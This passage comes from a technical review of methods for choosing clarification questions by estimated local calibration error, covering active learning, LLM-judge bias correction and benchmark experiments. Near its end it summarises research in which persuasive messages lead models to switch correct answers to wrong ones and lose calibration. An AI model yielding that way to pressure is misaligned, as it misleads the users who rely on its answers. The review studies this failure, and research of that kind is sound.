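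The algorithm always runs for T rounds, even if the model could answer correctly after one. The information-gain procedure that Chan and colleagues build on stops when no remaining question would add information about the answer. A similar rule for local error could stop when the error at the original request is small. Using the largest error among the candidates would work less well, because it can stay high for irrelevant questions long after the model can answer the request correctly.

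In step 5, the algorithm maximises the error at a candidate, while in step 8 it returns an answer to the user's request. These errors are at different queries, and reducing one need not reduce the other. The printed notation makes them look the same because it uses x for both the request and each candidate.

### The schedule

Li and colleagues designed the schedule to give rare queries their turn in later rounds. Its simplest form is

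β(t) = 1 + (t/T) · (β_max − 1)

where β_max is the final power. They describe the sampling distribution at that power as nearly uniform, although, as already noted, powers above 1 favour common queries. Suppose three queries have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each cube by this sum gives about 0.781, 0.169 and 0.050.

| Power β | First query | Second query | Third query |
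|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.169 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.919 | 0.071 | 0.009 |

The first query is 2.5 times as likely as the third at the start, about 16 times as likely at a power of 3, and about 98 times as likely at a power of 5. The logistic and exponential schedules that Li and colleagues also suggest have the same problem because they raise the power above 1.

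This affects which errors the algorithm can find, because step 5 chooses only among the candidates drawn in step 3. Ten independent draws miss the third query about 11% of the time at a power of 1 and about 60% of the time at a power of 3. With uniform sampling, they would miss it less than 2% of the time. If the largest local error is at a rare query, the printed schedule makes the algorithm less likely to find it in later rounds, which are meant for finding rare queries.

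A falling schedule such as β(t) = 1 − t/T would match the description.

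## How can local error be estimated before the answer is known?

Computing the local error at a query requires the target, but an assistant usually needs this error to decide whether to ask for the target. In their tests, Li and colleagues get the target from a second model with access to the user's intent. A deployed assistant has no such model, so it must infer the error from answers to other queries or from a stand-in for the user.

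The model's belief isn't enough by itself. Suppose a yes/no question has one right answer and the model gives "yes" a probability of q. The total variation distance (TV) is 1 − q if the answer is yes and q if it is no. If the model averages these two errors using its own belief, it expects an error of

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

This is 0.50 for a belief of 50% and 0.095 for a belief of 95%. It ranks yes/no questions in the same order as entropy, so it also misses confident mistakes.

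Population targets are easier in one respect than a single user's reply, because votes on a query can be collected gradually. A developer could buy five votes on each of many queries, compare the shares with the model's belief, and buy more votes only where the two seem far apart. Five votes give only a rough estimate, though. When the model correctly predicts an even split, the estimated TV averages 0.19 rather than 0.

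### Labels at similar forecasts

*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) estimates the error at an unlabelled query from the labels of queries with similar forecasts. Its image classifiers start with a few labelled images and a large unlabelled pool, and in each round they select images from the pool for a person to label.

For an unlabelled query x with forecast h(x), they first estimate how often each answer occurs near that forecast:

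ĉ(x) = Σ k(h(x), h(x_i)) · y_i / Σ k(h(x), h(x_i))

The sums run over the labelled queries, and y_i is 1 for the observed answer and 0 for the others. The kernel k gives more weight to labelled queries whose forecasts are closer to h(x). The estimated error is the sum of |ĉ(x) − h(x)| over all answers, which is twice the TV between ĉ(x) and h(x).

Their kernel comes from the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1:

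k(h(x), h(x_i)) = [ Γ(Σ α_j) / Π Γ(α_j) ] · Π h_j(x)^(α_j − 1), with α_j = h_j(x_i)/b + 1

The index j runs over the possible answers, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The bandwidth b controls how far each label's influence spreads. In the experiments, b is 0.001. With two possible answers, this means a label at a forecast of 70% mostly influences forecasts within about three percentage points of 70%.

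A larger bandwidth makes the calculation easy to do by hand. With two answers, b = 0.1 and a labelled forecast of 80%, the weight is 11 times the probability of getting eight heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability h(x). The factor of 11 cancels in the fraction, so the table leaves it out. Suppose four people have each answered one comparison, and the pool contains two more, on which the model gives reply A 80% and 50%:

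| Model's forecast for A | Person's choice | Weight for the 80% query | Weight for the 50% query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | B | 0.302 | 0.044 |
| 70% | A | 0.201 | 0.117 |
| 50% | A | 0.026 | 0.246 |
| 30% | B | 0.001 | 0.117 |

For the 80% query, the two people who chose A have a combined weight of 0.227 out of 0.530, so the estimated share is 43% and the gap is 0.37. For the 50% query, the estimated share is 69% and the gap is 0.19. Bui and colleagues' method would select the first query, while an entropy rule would select the second.

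Four labels are far too few to rely on. If the first person had chosen A instead of B, the estimated shares would be almost 100% and 78%. The gaps would then be 0.20 and 0.28, and the method would pick the other query.

### The order of selection

Bui and colleagues rank the pool by estimated error and use uncertainty only to break ties, choosing the query whose highest predicted probability is lowest. They reason that a model's uncertainty is unreliable while its forecasts are badly calibrated. To demonstrate this, they randomly rescaled a classifier's internal scores. On handwritten digits, choosing the images the classifier was least confident about then gave lower accuracy and worse calibration than their method.

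It isn't clear how often the second criterion, uncertainty, affects the order. The estimated error is continuous, so two different forecasts should almost never tie exactly. Identical forecasts do tie, but they also have the same top probability, so uncertainty can't separate them. The published demonstration code sorts the errors without rounding them, so it doesn't treat near-ties as ties either.

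The code has one possible source of ties, which is the minimum it sets for the sum of the weights. Because of this minimum, a forecast far from every labelled one gets an estimated share near 0 for every answer. Its estimated error is then about 1, whatever the forecast, and several such queries could tie because of limited numerical precision. The method therefore also tends to select forecasts unlike any it has labels for, which may be useful but has little to do with calibration.

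According to Bui and colleagues, uncertainty determines a larger share of the selections in later rounds, when the errors are smaller and more uniform. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the full ordering also did better than estimated error alone, so the second criterion seems to have some effect. On photographs of house numbers, one weighted sum of the two scores did better than the full ordering, but an equally weighted sum did worse.

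A simple calculation suggests how to combine them when each question has two possible answers, one of which is right. If the model's confidence in its top answer is q and the accuracy at that confidence is c, the expected local error in TV is

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q = 2q(1 − q) + (2q − 1)(q − c)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty and the second is the overconfidence, which is weighted more heavily when the model is more confident. Suppose the model is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time. The expected error is 0.095 + 0.315 = 0.41, which is still below the 0.50 for a 50/50 belief. A rule based on expected local error would therefore rank the confident query above the 50/50 one only if answers at that confidence were wrong more than half the time. Bui and colleagues' rule would rank it higher if its gap between confidence and accuracy were larger than the 50/50 query's gap.

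### What the two theorems assume

Theorem 4.1 states that the estimated shares converge to the true ones as labels accumulate. With n labels and K possible answers, the mean squared error is at most a constant times

1 / ( n · b^((K−1)/2) ) + b²

Local error is much harder to estimate when there are more possible answers, because two forecasts count as similar only if all their probabilities are close. With the best bandwidth, cutting this bound tenfold takes about 18 times as many labels for two answers and about 1,800 times as many for ten.

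The theorem allows the labelled queries to differ from the pool, as they will after several rounds of selection. Under this difference, called covariate shift, the distribution of answers to each query stays the same. But the proof also assumes that the answers at each forecast have the same distribution in the labelled set and the pool. Suppose a model gives answer A 80% on two kinds of query, and the true shares are 80% on the first kind and 40% on the second. If earlier rounds labelled only the first kind, the estimated error for the second will be near 0 however many labels there are, while the true gap is 0.40. This can happen even if the selection rule uses only forecasts, because the model's forecasts were different before retraining.

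The labels used to estimate the error also train the model. A network that has memorised its labelled images may be 99% confident on them and right every time, so 99% confidence also looks trustworthy on images it hasn't seen. Bui and colleagues checked their estimator against a version that used the pool's true labels. On handwritten digits, the two estimates differed widely at first but converged as the labelled set grew.

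Theorem 4.2 states that if the estimates are unbiased and the average error on the selected queries is at most ε after training, then the average error on the rest of the pool is also at most ε, and the error on new data is at most slightly higher. The argument is that the method selected the queries with the largest errors, so the average error on the others can't be larger.

That holds for the model that made the selection, but training changes the model. If the selected queries had an average error of 0.60 and the others 0.20, training might reduce the first figure to 0.01 and leave the second unchanged. ε would then be 0.01 and the pool's average error 0.20. The proof holds only if retraining preserves the ranking of the errors, and training on the selected queries is likely to change it. The assumption of unbiased estimates is also doubtful, since absolute gaps computed from few labels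 tend to be too large.

### Results on images

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. Bui and colleagues tested six image datasets with ten random seeds each, starting with between 20 and 30,000 labels. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and accuracy after the final round. BADGE, an older method, selects images that the model is uncertain about and that differ from one another.

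| Images | Random | Least confident | BADGE | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.058, 93.2% | 0.033, 95.5% | 0.032, 95.7% | 0.030, 95.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.200, 77.9% | 0.188, 79.6% | 0.186, 80.3% | 0.165, 81.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.103, 87.6% | 0.087, 89.5% | 0.088, 89.6% | 0.081, 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.287, 63.8% | 0.278, 66.1% | 0.270, 67.0% | 0.261, 67.0% |
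| CIFAR-10-LT (unbalanced classes) | 0.299, 61.9% | 0.289, 63.4% | 0.275, 64.6% | 0.262, 65.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.240, 60.1% | 0.235, 60.7% | 0.228, 60.8% | 0.223, 61.0% |

The new method had the lowest ECE on all six, though the advantage was often small. On MNIST the advantage was clearest early on. After ten rounds the new method's ECE was 0.089, against 0.109 for the next-best method, but by the end the difference had shrunk to 0.001, which is within the variation between seeds.

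A more accurate model tends to have a lower ECE, as Yang and colleagues found for language models, so part of the improvement may come from accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, the method tied with BADGE on accuracy but had a lower ECE, so higher accuracy can't explain that difference. All the CIFAR-10 classifiers remained badly calibrated.

Redundant selections also seem to be a problem. On the unbalanced images, Bui and colleagues added a step that groups similar candidates and spreads the selection across the groups. This cut the ECE from 0.262 to 0.244 and raised accuracy from 65.0% to 66.5%.

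They also compared their method with temperature scaling, which needs separate labels. On MNIST, setting aside 20% of the labels for temperature scaling lowered the accuracy of the least-confident rule and gave a worse ECE than their method. This is a reason for caution when labels are scarce, but a developer with plenty of labels could set some aside.

### Queries with the same forecast

The method compares a query only with others that have similar forecasts, so it estimates ordinary calibration error at that forecast rather than local error as Li and colleagues define it. The earlier model predicts 50/50 when the targets are 90% and 10%, so its local error is 0.40. Given enough labels from a random sample, the method would still estimate an error of 0 at every query. The model is also equally uncertain about every query, so the method can only choose among them arbitrarily.

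More labels don't help find these errors, because the estimate is already correct for what it measures. The estimator has to compare the queries themselves, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's miscalibration field does with a learned measure of similarity.

Bui and colleagues leave language models to future work. Their method should transfer most easily to comparisons of two replies, which always have the same two possible answers. It fits clarification questions less well because their possible answers vary. For example, "the current minister" and "on a phone" answer different questions, so their shares can't be averaged. A developer could pool only whether the model's top prediction was right, but this would discard the rest of the distribution.

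### A model in place of the person

One way to estimate local error is to use a stand-in for the target distribution. The stand-in answers the query itself, so this method doesn't require data from similar queries. For example, another model can play the user and answer a clarification question, or a model judge can predict which of two replies people would prefer. The estimated local error is the distance between the model's belief and the stand-in's belief.

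If the estimated TV is 0.30 and the stand-in is 0.20 from people's choices, the true error can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50 by the triangle inequality. Choosing the comparison with the largest estimate makes the problem worse, because a large disagreement can mean that the stand-in is wrong. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 70% of people prefer A, but the judge predicts 20%. On another comparison, the model predicts 90%, while the judge correctly predicts 60%. The estimated errors are 0.50 and 0.30, so the rule picks the comparison on which the model was right. The estimate can also miss a real error, because two models with similar training data may make the same mistake and therefore agree.

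Calibrating the judge first, on comparisons that people have already labelled, doesn't solve this. Du and colleagues show why with the discrepancy δ, the judge's probability minus the true one. Suppose the judge gives A 70% on two equally common kinds of comparison, and the true probabilities are 80% and 60%. The discrepancies are −0.10 and +0.10, which cancel, so the judge is calibrated. If a selection rule picks three comparisons of the second kind for every one of the first, δ averages +0.05, so the judge overstates A's popularity.

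This problem comes from selection rules that use anything besides the judge's probability, as choosing by disagreement between the model and the judge necessarily does. A rule that used only the judge's probability would avoid it, because it would select both kinds equally often.

Du and colleagues trace the effect on a reward model fitted to the judge's labels. Let X be the difference between two replies' features, such as their lengths. The fit goes wrong when the average of δ · X over the selected comparisons isn't 0. With ν for the original distribution of comparisons and ω for how much more often the rule selects a comparison than ν would, this average is

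E_ν[ δX ] + E_ν[ (ω − 1) δX ]

The second term comes from selection. It can be large even when the first is 0, and collecting more judge labels by the same rule doesn't shrink it.

### Correcting the judge

Du and colleagues address this by estimating people's preferences and the judge's bias together. People prefer A with log-odds X · θ, where θ holds the reward parameters, and the judge prefers A with log-odds X · θ + W · a. W describes features that might sway the judge, and a measures how much they do. Their method, Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), selects comparisons that help distinguish θ from a.

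In one of the paper's examples, θ and the bias a are single numbers. The judge's log-odds are 4θ + 2a on one type of comparison and 2θ − 4a on another. The first type depends more strongly on θ, so a method that ignores the bias uses only that type. It can then estimate only the sum 4θ + 2a, however many comparisons it uses. NAOD uses the first type two thirds of the time and the second type one third, which makes it possible to solve for θ. With as many human labels as judge labels, ignoring the bias gives about 2.1 times NAOD's expected loss.

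They tested NAOD on 49,635 human comparisons of chatbot replies from Chatbot Arena, with 17 judges and 15 combinations of label budgets. Their main measure was the loss from following the learned rewards instead of reference rewards fitted to separate human data:

| Source or selection of new labels | Average loss (thousandths) | Accuracy in predicting human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
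| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human and judge labels, highest entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Human and judge labels, random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Human and judge labels, ignoring bias in selection | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Human and judge labels, NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD cut the loss by 29% compared with the version that ignored the bias when selecting, and it did better in 14 of 15 random splits of the data. Selecting by entropy was worse than collecting nothing. All the rules that used judge labels fitted the same joint model, so the differences among them come from selection.

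NAOD was only 0.05 percentage points more accurate than random selection at predicting people's choices, and all the methods were much closer to guessing than to perfect prediction. The experiment supports adjusting for the judge's bias but gives little reason to expect the adjustment to produce accurate estimates of local error.

NAOD also needs a good description of the judge's bias. In the Chatbot Arena test, the researchers learned it from 8,575 earlier comparisons that both people and judges had labelled, many times the 32 to 512 new human labels. In a simulation with 960 new labels of each kind and few earlier comparisons, NAOD did worse than the method that ignored the bias. The two methods did equally well with about 960 earlier comparisons, and NAOD did better with 1,920.

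*DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026) first corrects for the judge's tendency to favour the reply in a particular position. A common fix, asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities, doesn't fully recover the judge's underlying preference. Suppose the judge prefers A by 1 on the log-odds scale and whichever reply comes first by 2. It gives A 95% when A is first and 27% when A is second. The average is 61%, but without the position effect the judge would give A 73%. *DIAL* therefore estimates the position effect separately and subtracts it on the log-odds scale.

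They then use a few human comparisons to adjust the judges' shared preferences towards people's. Suppose there are N items to rank. Human labels alone must determine N − 1 separate scores, while the judges' answers reduce the problem to a small number d of adjustable directions. With n human comparisons, the expected excess loss is roughly

(N − 1)/(2n) for human labels alone, and d/(2n) + Δ with the judges

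where Δ is the error that remains if no adjustment of the judges can match people exactly. For 50 items, three directions and 500 human comparisons, the judges help if Δ is below 0.046. With 5,000 comparisons, they help only if it is below 0.0046. The result treats the judges' shared preferences as known exactly, so the real thresholds are probably stricter. It gives a clear reason to rely on stand-ins less as human labels accumulate, and Cai and colleagues' method adjusts the weight of the judges accordingly.

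### What each route needs

| Source of the estimate | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Labels at similar forecasts | Many labels and the same possible answers at each query | Opposite errors at the same forecast cancel |
| Labels at similar inputs | Many labels and a measure of similarity that groups queries with similar errors | Opposite errors among neighbours cancel |
| Uncorrected stand-in | A model close to the target at each query | It reports its own errors as the model's, or shares them |
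| Corrected stand-in | Human labels and a good description of the stand-in's bias | A poor description can do more harm than good |

The choice of method depends mainly on what data a developer already has. A company with a large archive of human comparisons can search it for similar inputs and also use it to check whether its measure of similarity works. An assistant that has just received an ambiguous request has no labels from that user, so it will usually depend on a stand-in. A stand-in can suggest what users in general might mean, but it can't show what this user wants.

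A developer with a population target can test any of these estimates with two votes on each of a few hundred randomly chosen queries. If the model gives A a probability of q and the two votes are y₁ and y₂, with 1 for A and 0 for B, the product

(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)

averages exactly (p − q)², the squared local error, provided the two people vote independently. For a forecast of 70% and an even split, the product is 0.09 a quarter of the time, −0.21 half of the time and 0.49 a quarter of the time, which averages 0.04, or 0.20². Single products are very noisy, but over 400 such queries the standard error is only about 0.014. If queries with high estimated errors don't have a clearly higher average than the rest, the estimate isn't finding the local errors.

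## Does choosing by local error work in experiments?

The direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who proposed the rule. In their experiments, an assistant that asked the clarification question with the largest estimated local error usually did better than one that asked a random question or made its own choice. But the assistant using the rule chose with the help of a second model that had access to the user's intended meaning and the correct answer. The results therefore show how the rule performs with information that a deployed assistant doesn't have.

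### Detective cases and puzzles

Their first experiment used AR-Bench, a benchmark in which a model starts with too little information and has to ask for more. In its detective cases, the model reads about a murder and names one of five suspects. In one case, a historian dies in a mansion library, and the murderer is a former colleague who believed he had plagiarised her research. In its situation puzzles, the model has to explain an odd event, such as how a man who has never left his home town was seen in two countries at once. (He has a twin.)

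In each turn, the tested model wrote one question of at most 20 words. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the full solution, replied with yes, no or a short fact, or said that the question didn't matter. Li and colleagues then sampled eight answers from the tested model and estimated their Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) from the target. They stopped after 20 turns and averaged this error over 100 queries for each of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

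They report that the error started above 0.5, fell steadily and settled at around 0.2 within about ten turns. The starting value fits only the detective cases, since the plotted errors for the puzzles start lower. The error for Qwen2.5-7B came close to 0 by turn 15, while the error for a larger Qwen2.5 model began to level off only around turn 18, at about 0.23. Qwen2.5-7B also played the informant, which may have helped it.

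In the detective cases, if the target puts all its probability on the murderer, a model that gives each of the five suspects 20% has a JS of 0.61 bits. With the same target, an average JS of 0.2 bits means the model gives the murderer an average probability between 65% and 80%.

However, the published curves are inconsistent on this reading. With a single murderer, JS in bits can't exceed the probability the model gives to the innocent suspects, so a JS above 0.5 requires an error rate above 0.5. But the plotted error rates stay below 0.2 from the first turn. Li and colleagues don't explain how they constructed the target for this experiment, so it isn't clear which of the two measures to trust.

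A fall in the error was also to be expected. The model has to produce a question that best distinguishes the true murderer, and the prompt has no rule against naming a suspect. A model that asks "Is it Professor Hartman?" and then moves on to the next suspect needs at most four of its twenty questions to find the murderer.

The experiment shows that models can use truthful replies, but it doesn't test the selection rule. Each model wrote and asked one question per turn, without comparing the local errors of several candidates.

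### Choosing among candidate questions

The second experiment does compare ways of choosing, using AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and an altered version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Li and colleagues made the HotpotQA questions ambiguous by first converting each one into a graph of its meaning. GPT-4o removed key details from the graph and blurred some of its relations, and a vaguer question was then generated from the edited graph.

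In each turn, Qwen2.5-7B or LLaMA3-8B wrote a list of candidate questions. Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one: picking at random, using the model's own pick for the most informative question, and taking the question with the largest estimated local error. A simulated user then replied, and the conversation continued for up to ten turns.

Calibration error, error rate and entropy fell fastest when the assistant chose by local error, on both datasets and with both models. The model's own choice was sometimes worse than a random one, which Li and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. They present these results as curves without error bars.

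The most useful outcome is the rate of valid answers, the share of sampled answers that match the correct answer in meaning. It is what a user would care about most, and unlike the calibration error for free-text answers, it doesn't depend on the questionable scaling of the grades. The rate rose during the conversation and was highest with the local rule for both models.

Li and colleagues tried candidate lists of different lengths and, for each model, used the length that scored best on the measures they report, about 10 or 15 questions, in the main results. This probably favours the local rule, because the length of the list should matter less for a random choice. Testing the chosen lengths on new questions would have removed this doubt.

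### Factual questions and tools

Li and colleagues also tested the rule with Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA and on ToolBench, a set of tasks that require calling software tools. On TruthfulQA, the assistant asked whether specific claims were true, and the second model replied with evidence. On ToolBench, the assistant saw the task and the names of the tools, while the second model also saw their documentation and the correct sequence of calls. The table gives the calibration error after each turn and the error rate after the last:

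| Data and choice of question | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Error rate, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, largest local error | 0.601 | 0.422 | 0.421 | 0.405 | 0.373 | 0.127 |
| TruthfulQA, random | 0.603 | 0.469 | 0.463 | 0.442 | 0.424 | 0.200 |
| TruthfulQA, model's own choice | 0.604 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.439 | 0.420 | 0.223 |
| ToolBench, largest local error | 0.793 | 0.705 | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.600 | 0.261 |
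| ToolBench, random | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.670 | 0.628 | 0.665 | 0.305 |
| ToolBench, model's own choice | 0.807 | 0.657 | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.622 | 0.294 |

On TruthfulQA, the local rule was ahead of the random choice from turn 2 onward. Its lead was 0.047 at turn 2 and 0.051 at turn 5, so the later choices added little to it.

The ToolBench results are weaker. Li and colleagues write that their method "consistently achieves lower calibration error", but at turn 2 the local rule had higher error than both alternatives. At turn 5, its error was 0.022 lower than that of the model's own choice, but 0.014 of that gap was already there at turn 1. From turn 1 to turn 5, error fell by 0.193 with the local rule and by nearly as much, 0.185, with the model's own choice.

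Noise could easily account for differences of this size. With random choice on ToolBench, the error rose by 0.037 between the last two turns, which is more than the local rule's final lead over the model's own choice. Each average covers 100 queries, so if the errors on single queries had a standard deviation of 0.2, each average would have a standard error of 0.02, and the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of about 0.03. The methods probably used the same queries, which would make the comparison more precise, but the individual results are needed to tell by how much.

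These two tests are also less like conversations with users than they look. A user who asks a factual question usually can't confirm whether the assistant's claims are true. In these tests, the second model acts more like a reference work, so the experiment is closer to a test of what to look up.

### Access to the correct answer

The largest problem with the comparison is that only the local rule uses replies from the second model, which has seen the user's intent and the correct answer, before choosing a question. With ten candidates, it gets replies to ten questions per turn, although only one reply enters the conversation. Over ten turns, it gets replies to 100 questions, compared with ten for each of the other methods.

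A deployed assistant could compute the same score only by asking the user all ten questions, and it would then have no reason to use just one of the ten replies.

The experiment therefore changes two things at once, the selection rule and the information available to it. Li and colleagues could have separated them by giving the other methods the same information, for instance by giving the model the ten informed replies before it picks a question. Or they could have scored the candidates with a stand-in that has access to neither the intent nor the answer, which is also the version that somebody could deploy.

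Still, the local rule beat a random choice with this help, so it may be worth trying to estimate local error without it. The experiment gives an optimistic estimate of the rule's benefit, and errors in a real stand-in would probably reduce that benefit.

A second concern is that the selection rule and the main outcome are both based on calibration error. This is less circular than it sounds because the rule uses the error at a clarification question, while the outcome is the error at the user's request.

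Still, the measurements aren't independent, because the second model plays the user, groups the replies by meaning and grades the final answers. If it graded answers that repeat its own wording too leniently, for example, a method that got longer replies from it would score better without being more accurate. This could also affect the rate of valid answers, which depends on a model's judgment of whether two answers mean the same thing.

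No people took part in any of these experiments, and the simulated user is unusually helpful. In the example about the Indian minister, the assistant asked whether the user meant the current minister or a past one. The simulated user answered that it meant a past one, "specifically the 10th one", which settled what it wanted even though the question hadn't asked for the number. Li and colleagues prompt the simulated user to state the missing detail, so even a vague question might bring out the whole intent. Real users often answer only what they were asked, and some misunderstand the question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users are a limitation.

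### Irrelevant questions and missing comparisons

Because the simulated user is instructed to call irrelevant questions irrelevant, such questions could get the highest possible score. Li and colleagues don't report checking for this. They could have counted how many selected questions received a "not relevant" reply, or removed such candidates before choosing.

Their prompts offer some protection. The second model must treat a question as relevant if it narrows down the user's intent at all, even if the final answer would stay the same. But the prompt for candidates requires every question to address a different ambiguity, and a short request rarely contains ten or fifteen ambiguities, so the last few questions on a list may well be irrelevant. This could explain the finding that lists could become too long, but so could the winner's curse.

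The method can't have chosen irrelevant questions most of the time, because it would then hardly have beaten random choice. But if it chose them in one turn out of five, the reported results would understate how well it could do with a relevance filter.

The experiments also leave out the most obvious alternatives, such as choosing by entropy. Li and colleagues could have computed entropy from the assistant's five simulated replies to each candidate, which they already had. Without that comparison, their results can't show that local error is a better guide than uncertainty, which is the main claim for the rule.

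The model's own choice is an easy baseline to beat. In the 20 Questions game described earlier, choosing questions by entropy or by expected information gain raised GPT-4o's success rate far above what it achieved by simply asking questions, and neither method needed to know the target. The two models in Li and colleagues' selection experiments are small and date from 2024. A more capable model might write better candidates and choose better among them, so any selection rule would help it less.

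### Conformal information pursuit

Several other methods choose questions without access to the answer in the case at hand. One is the method of Chan and colleagues described earlier, which asks the question that should leave the fewest plausible answers. They tested it on 20 Questions with 20 animals, with Llama-3.1-8B as the guesser. The table gives averages over five runs with their standard deviations. "Uncertainty of Thoughts" is an older method that simulates several questions ahead:

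| Method | Replies | Questions asked | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | Yes or no | 13.6 | 57% ± 13 |
| Information gain from the model's probabilities | Yes or no | 11.4 | 31% ± 4 |
| Conformal information pursuit | Yes or no | 11.9 | 37% ± 11 |
| Information gain from the model's probabilities | Free text | 10.0 | 65% ± 18 |
| Conformal information pursuit | Free text | 10.6 | 83% ± 5 |

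With free-text replies, the new method scored 18 percentage points higher than information gain computed from the model's own probabilities. The standard error of this difference is about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. With yes/no replies, the difference was only 6 points, and the method that looked ahead did much better than both. Chan and colleagues compare the 83% their method scored with free-text replies to the 57% the look-ahead method scored with yes/no replies. But a free-text reply can reveal much more than a yes or no, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method chooses better questions.

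How much the choice of question matters also depends on the type of reply. In another version of the game, the guesser had to choose from 85 fixed questions about the animals' attributes. Random choice was far behind when replies were yes/no, but with free-text replies it caught up after the first six questions. When replies are detailed and every question is relevant, an assistant with many turns gains little from a clever rule for choosing questions.

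Chan and colleagues then tested a more realistic task, MediQ, in which one model plays a doctor and another a patient. The doctor must answer a multiple-choice exam question about the patient. In internal medicine and paediatrics, their method was more accurate at every turn than information gain computed from the model's probabilities. In neurology, the two did about equally well, but only 36 cases were available for setting the method's threshold, and its sets contained the right answer less often than intended.

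This test also uses information that a real doctor wouldn't have. Chan and colleagues turned each fact in the patient's record into a candidate question, so every candidate has an answer and none is far off the subject. But they gave both selection rules the same candidates, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiments only one method benefited from the hidden information.

### Deciding whether to ask

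An assistant that asks a question in every turn also wastes the user's time when the request is already clear. *Interactive Large Language Models for Reliable Answering Under Incomplete Context* (Pang et al., 2025) describes a method, LaMSeI, that measures the model's uncertainty about a request and asks a question only if that uncertainty is high. It then uses active learning techniques to pick the most informative of several candidate questions. Across question-answering benchmarks with missing context, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 50.9%.

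This increase combines the effects of deciding when to ask, choosing the question and receiving the reply, so it doesn't measure the selection rule alone. Unlike Li and colleagues, Pang et al. also ran experiments with human participants. LaMSeI's answers were better than or comparable to those of other methods in more than 82% of cases. That figure includes ties, so the share of clear wins could be much smaller.

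Like the entropy rules discussed earlier, LaMSeI can miss confident mistakes. If the assistant is 95% sure that the user means the current minister, it may not ask.

### Choosing questions for a whole group

*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a system for a population target using real people's answers. The system chooses both which survey question to ask next and which respondents to ask. The test used recorded answers from three surveys, including a large American election study, rather than live interviews.

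The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on answers from respondents in the American South and tested on respondents from the West. In each trial, the system could choose from 20 questions and had to predict everyone's answers to five others it never asked. It picked the question with the highest expected information gain about those five, based on the model's predictions. A separate network, which links people with similar characteristics and answers, then filled in the answers of those who weren't asked.

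When the system could ask only 10% of respondents in each round, its accuracy on the election study was, in relative terms, 17.1% higher than the best alternative's after one round and 12.6% higher after four. In a separate test with the same budget, the system reached an accuracy of about 49%. A 12.6% relative gain to that level is between five and six percentage points.

Part of this comes from choosing respondents and filling in missing answers, so Ding and colleagues also compared ways of choosing questions alone. With the same network filling in missing answers, choosing questions by information gain was consistently more accurate than choosing them at random, and its lead grew over the rounds. But filling in missing answers made a larger difference than choosing good questions. When a language model filled them in for each person separately, without using the links between people, the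 benefit was unreliable.

Planning several questions ahead hardly helped. After four rounds, the simple method reached 48.8% and the planning method 48.5% when 10% of respondents could be asked, and both reached 50.7% when half could be asked. Planning did slightly better for the respondents who were hardest to predict, but not consistently.

These experiments measure how often the system predicts a person's answer correctly, not how far its belief is from the distribution of answers. They also do not test a rule based on local error, which would need the answers that the survey is supposed to collect.

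### When replies make the model worse

The simulated users in Li and colleagues' experiments are supposed to tell the truth, and the error falls as the conversation goes on. The error doesn't fall with every kind of feedback. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions and then tried to talk them out of their answers with randomly chosen persuasive messages. They measured ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each turn.

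With confidence read from token probabilities, a single persuasive message raised Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 0.064 to 0.264 on trivia questions (TriviaQA), from 0.073 to 0.216 on science questions, and from 0.241 to 0.350 on questions from web searches. Across three models, three datasets and five ways of measuring confidence, the ECE rose in 42 of 45 cases. The average increase was about 10 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B but only 3 for Gemma-2-9B.

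Llama-3.1-8B also changed correct answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In about 24% of the conversations in which its confidence rose, it switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Each of these questions has one correct answer, so when accuracy falls, the average local error of the model's answers, measured by total variation distance, rises.

Zhang and colleagues tried to mislead the models, so their results don't predict what happens when a cooperative user answers a clarification question. The results do show that the fall in Li and colleagues' curves depends on what the replies contain. Li and colleagues prompt the assistant to treat the user's replies as the main guide to what the user means. This is sensible for intentions, which the user knows best, but on factual questions like those in TruthfulQA, it would let a mistaken user lead the assistant to a wrong answer.

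Zhang and colleagues reduce the ECE by training a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal state at each turn. With this network, the ECE after the persuasive message was below 0.10 in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and 0.023 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. By itself, the network doesn't change the model's answers. If the message has switched the model from a correct answer to a wrong one, the network may now assign suitably low confidence to the wrong answer, but the model's sampled answers are as far from the truth as before.
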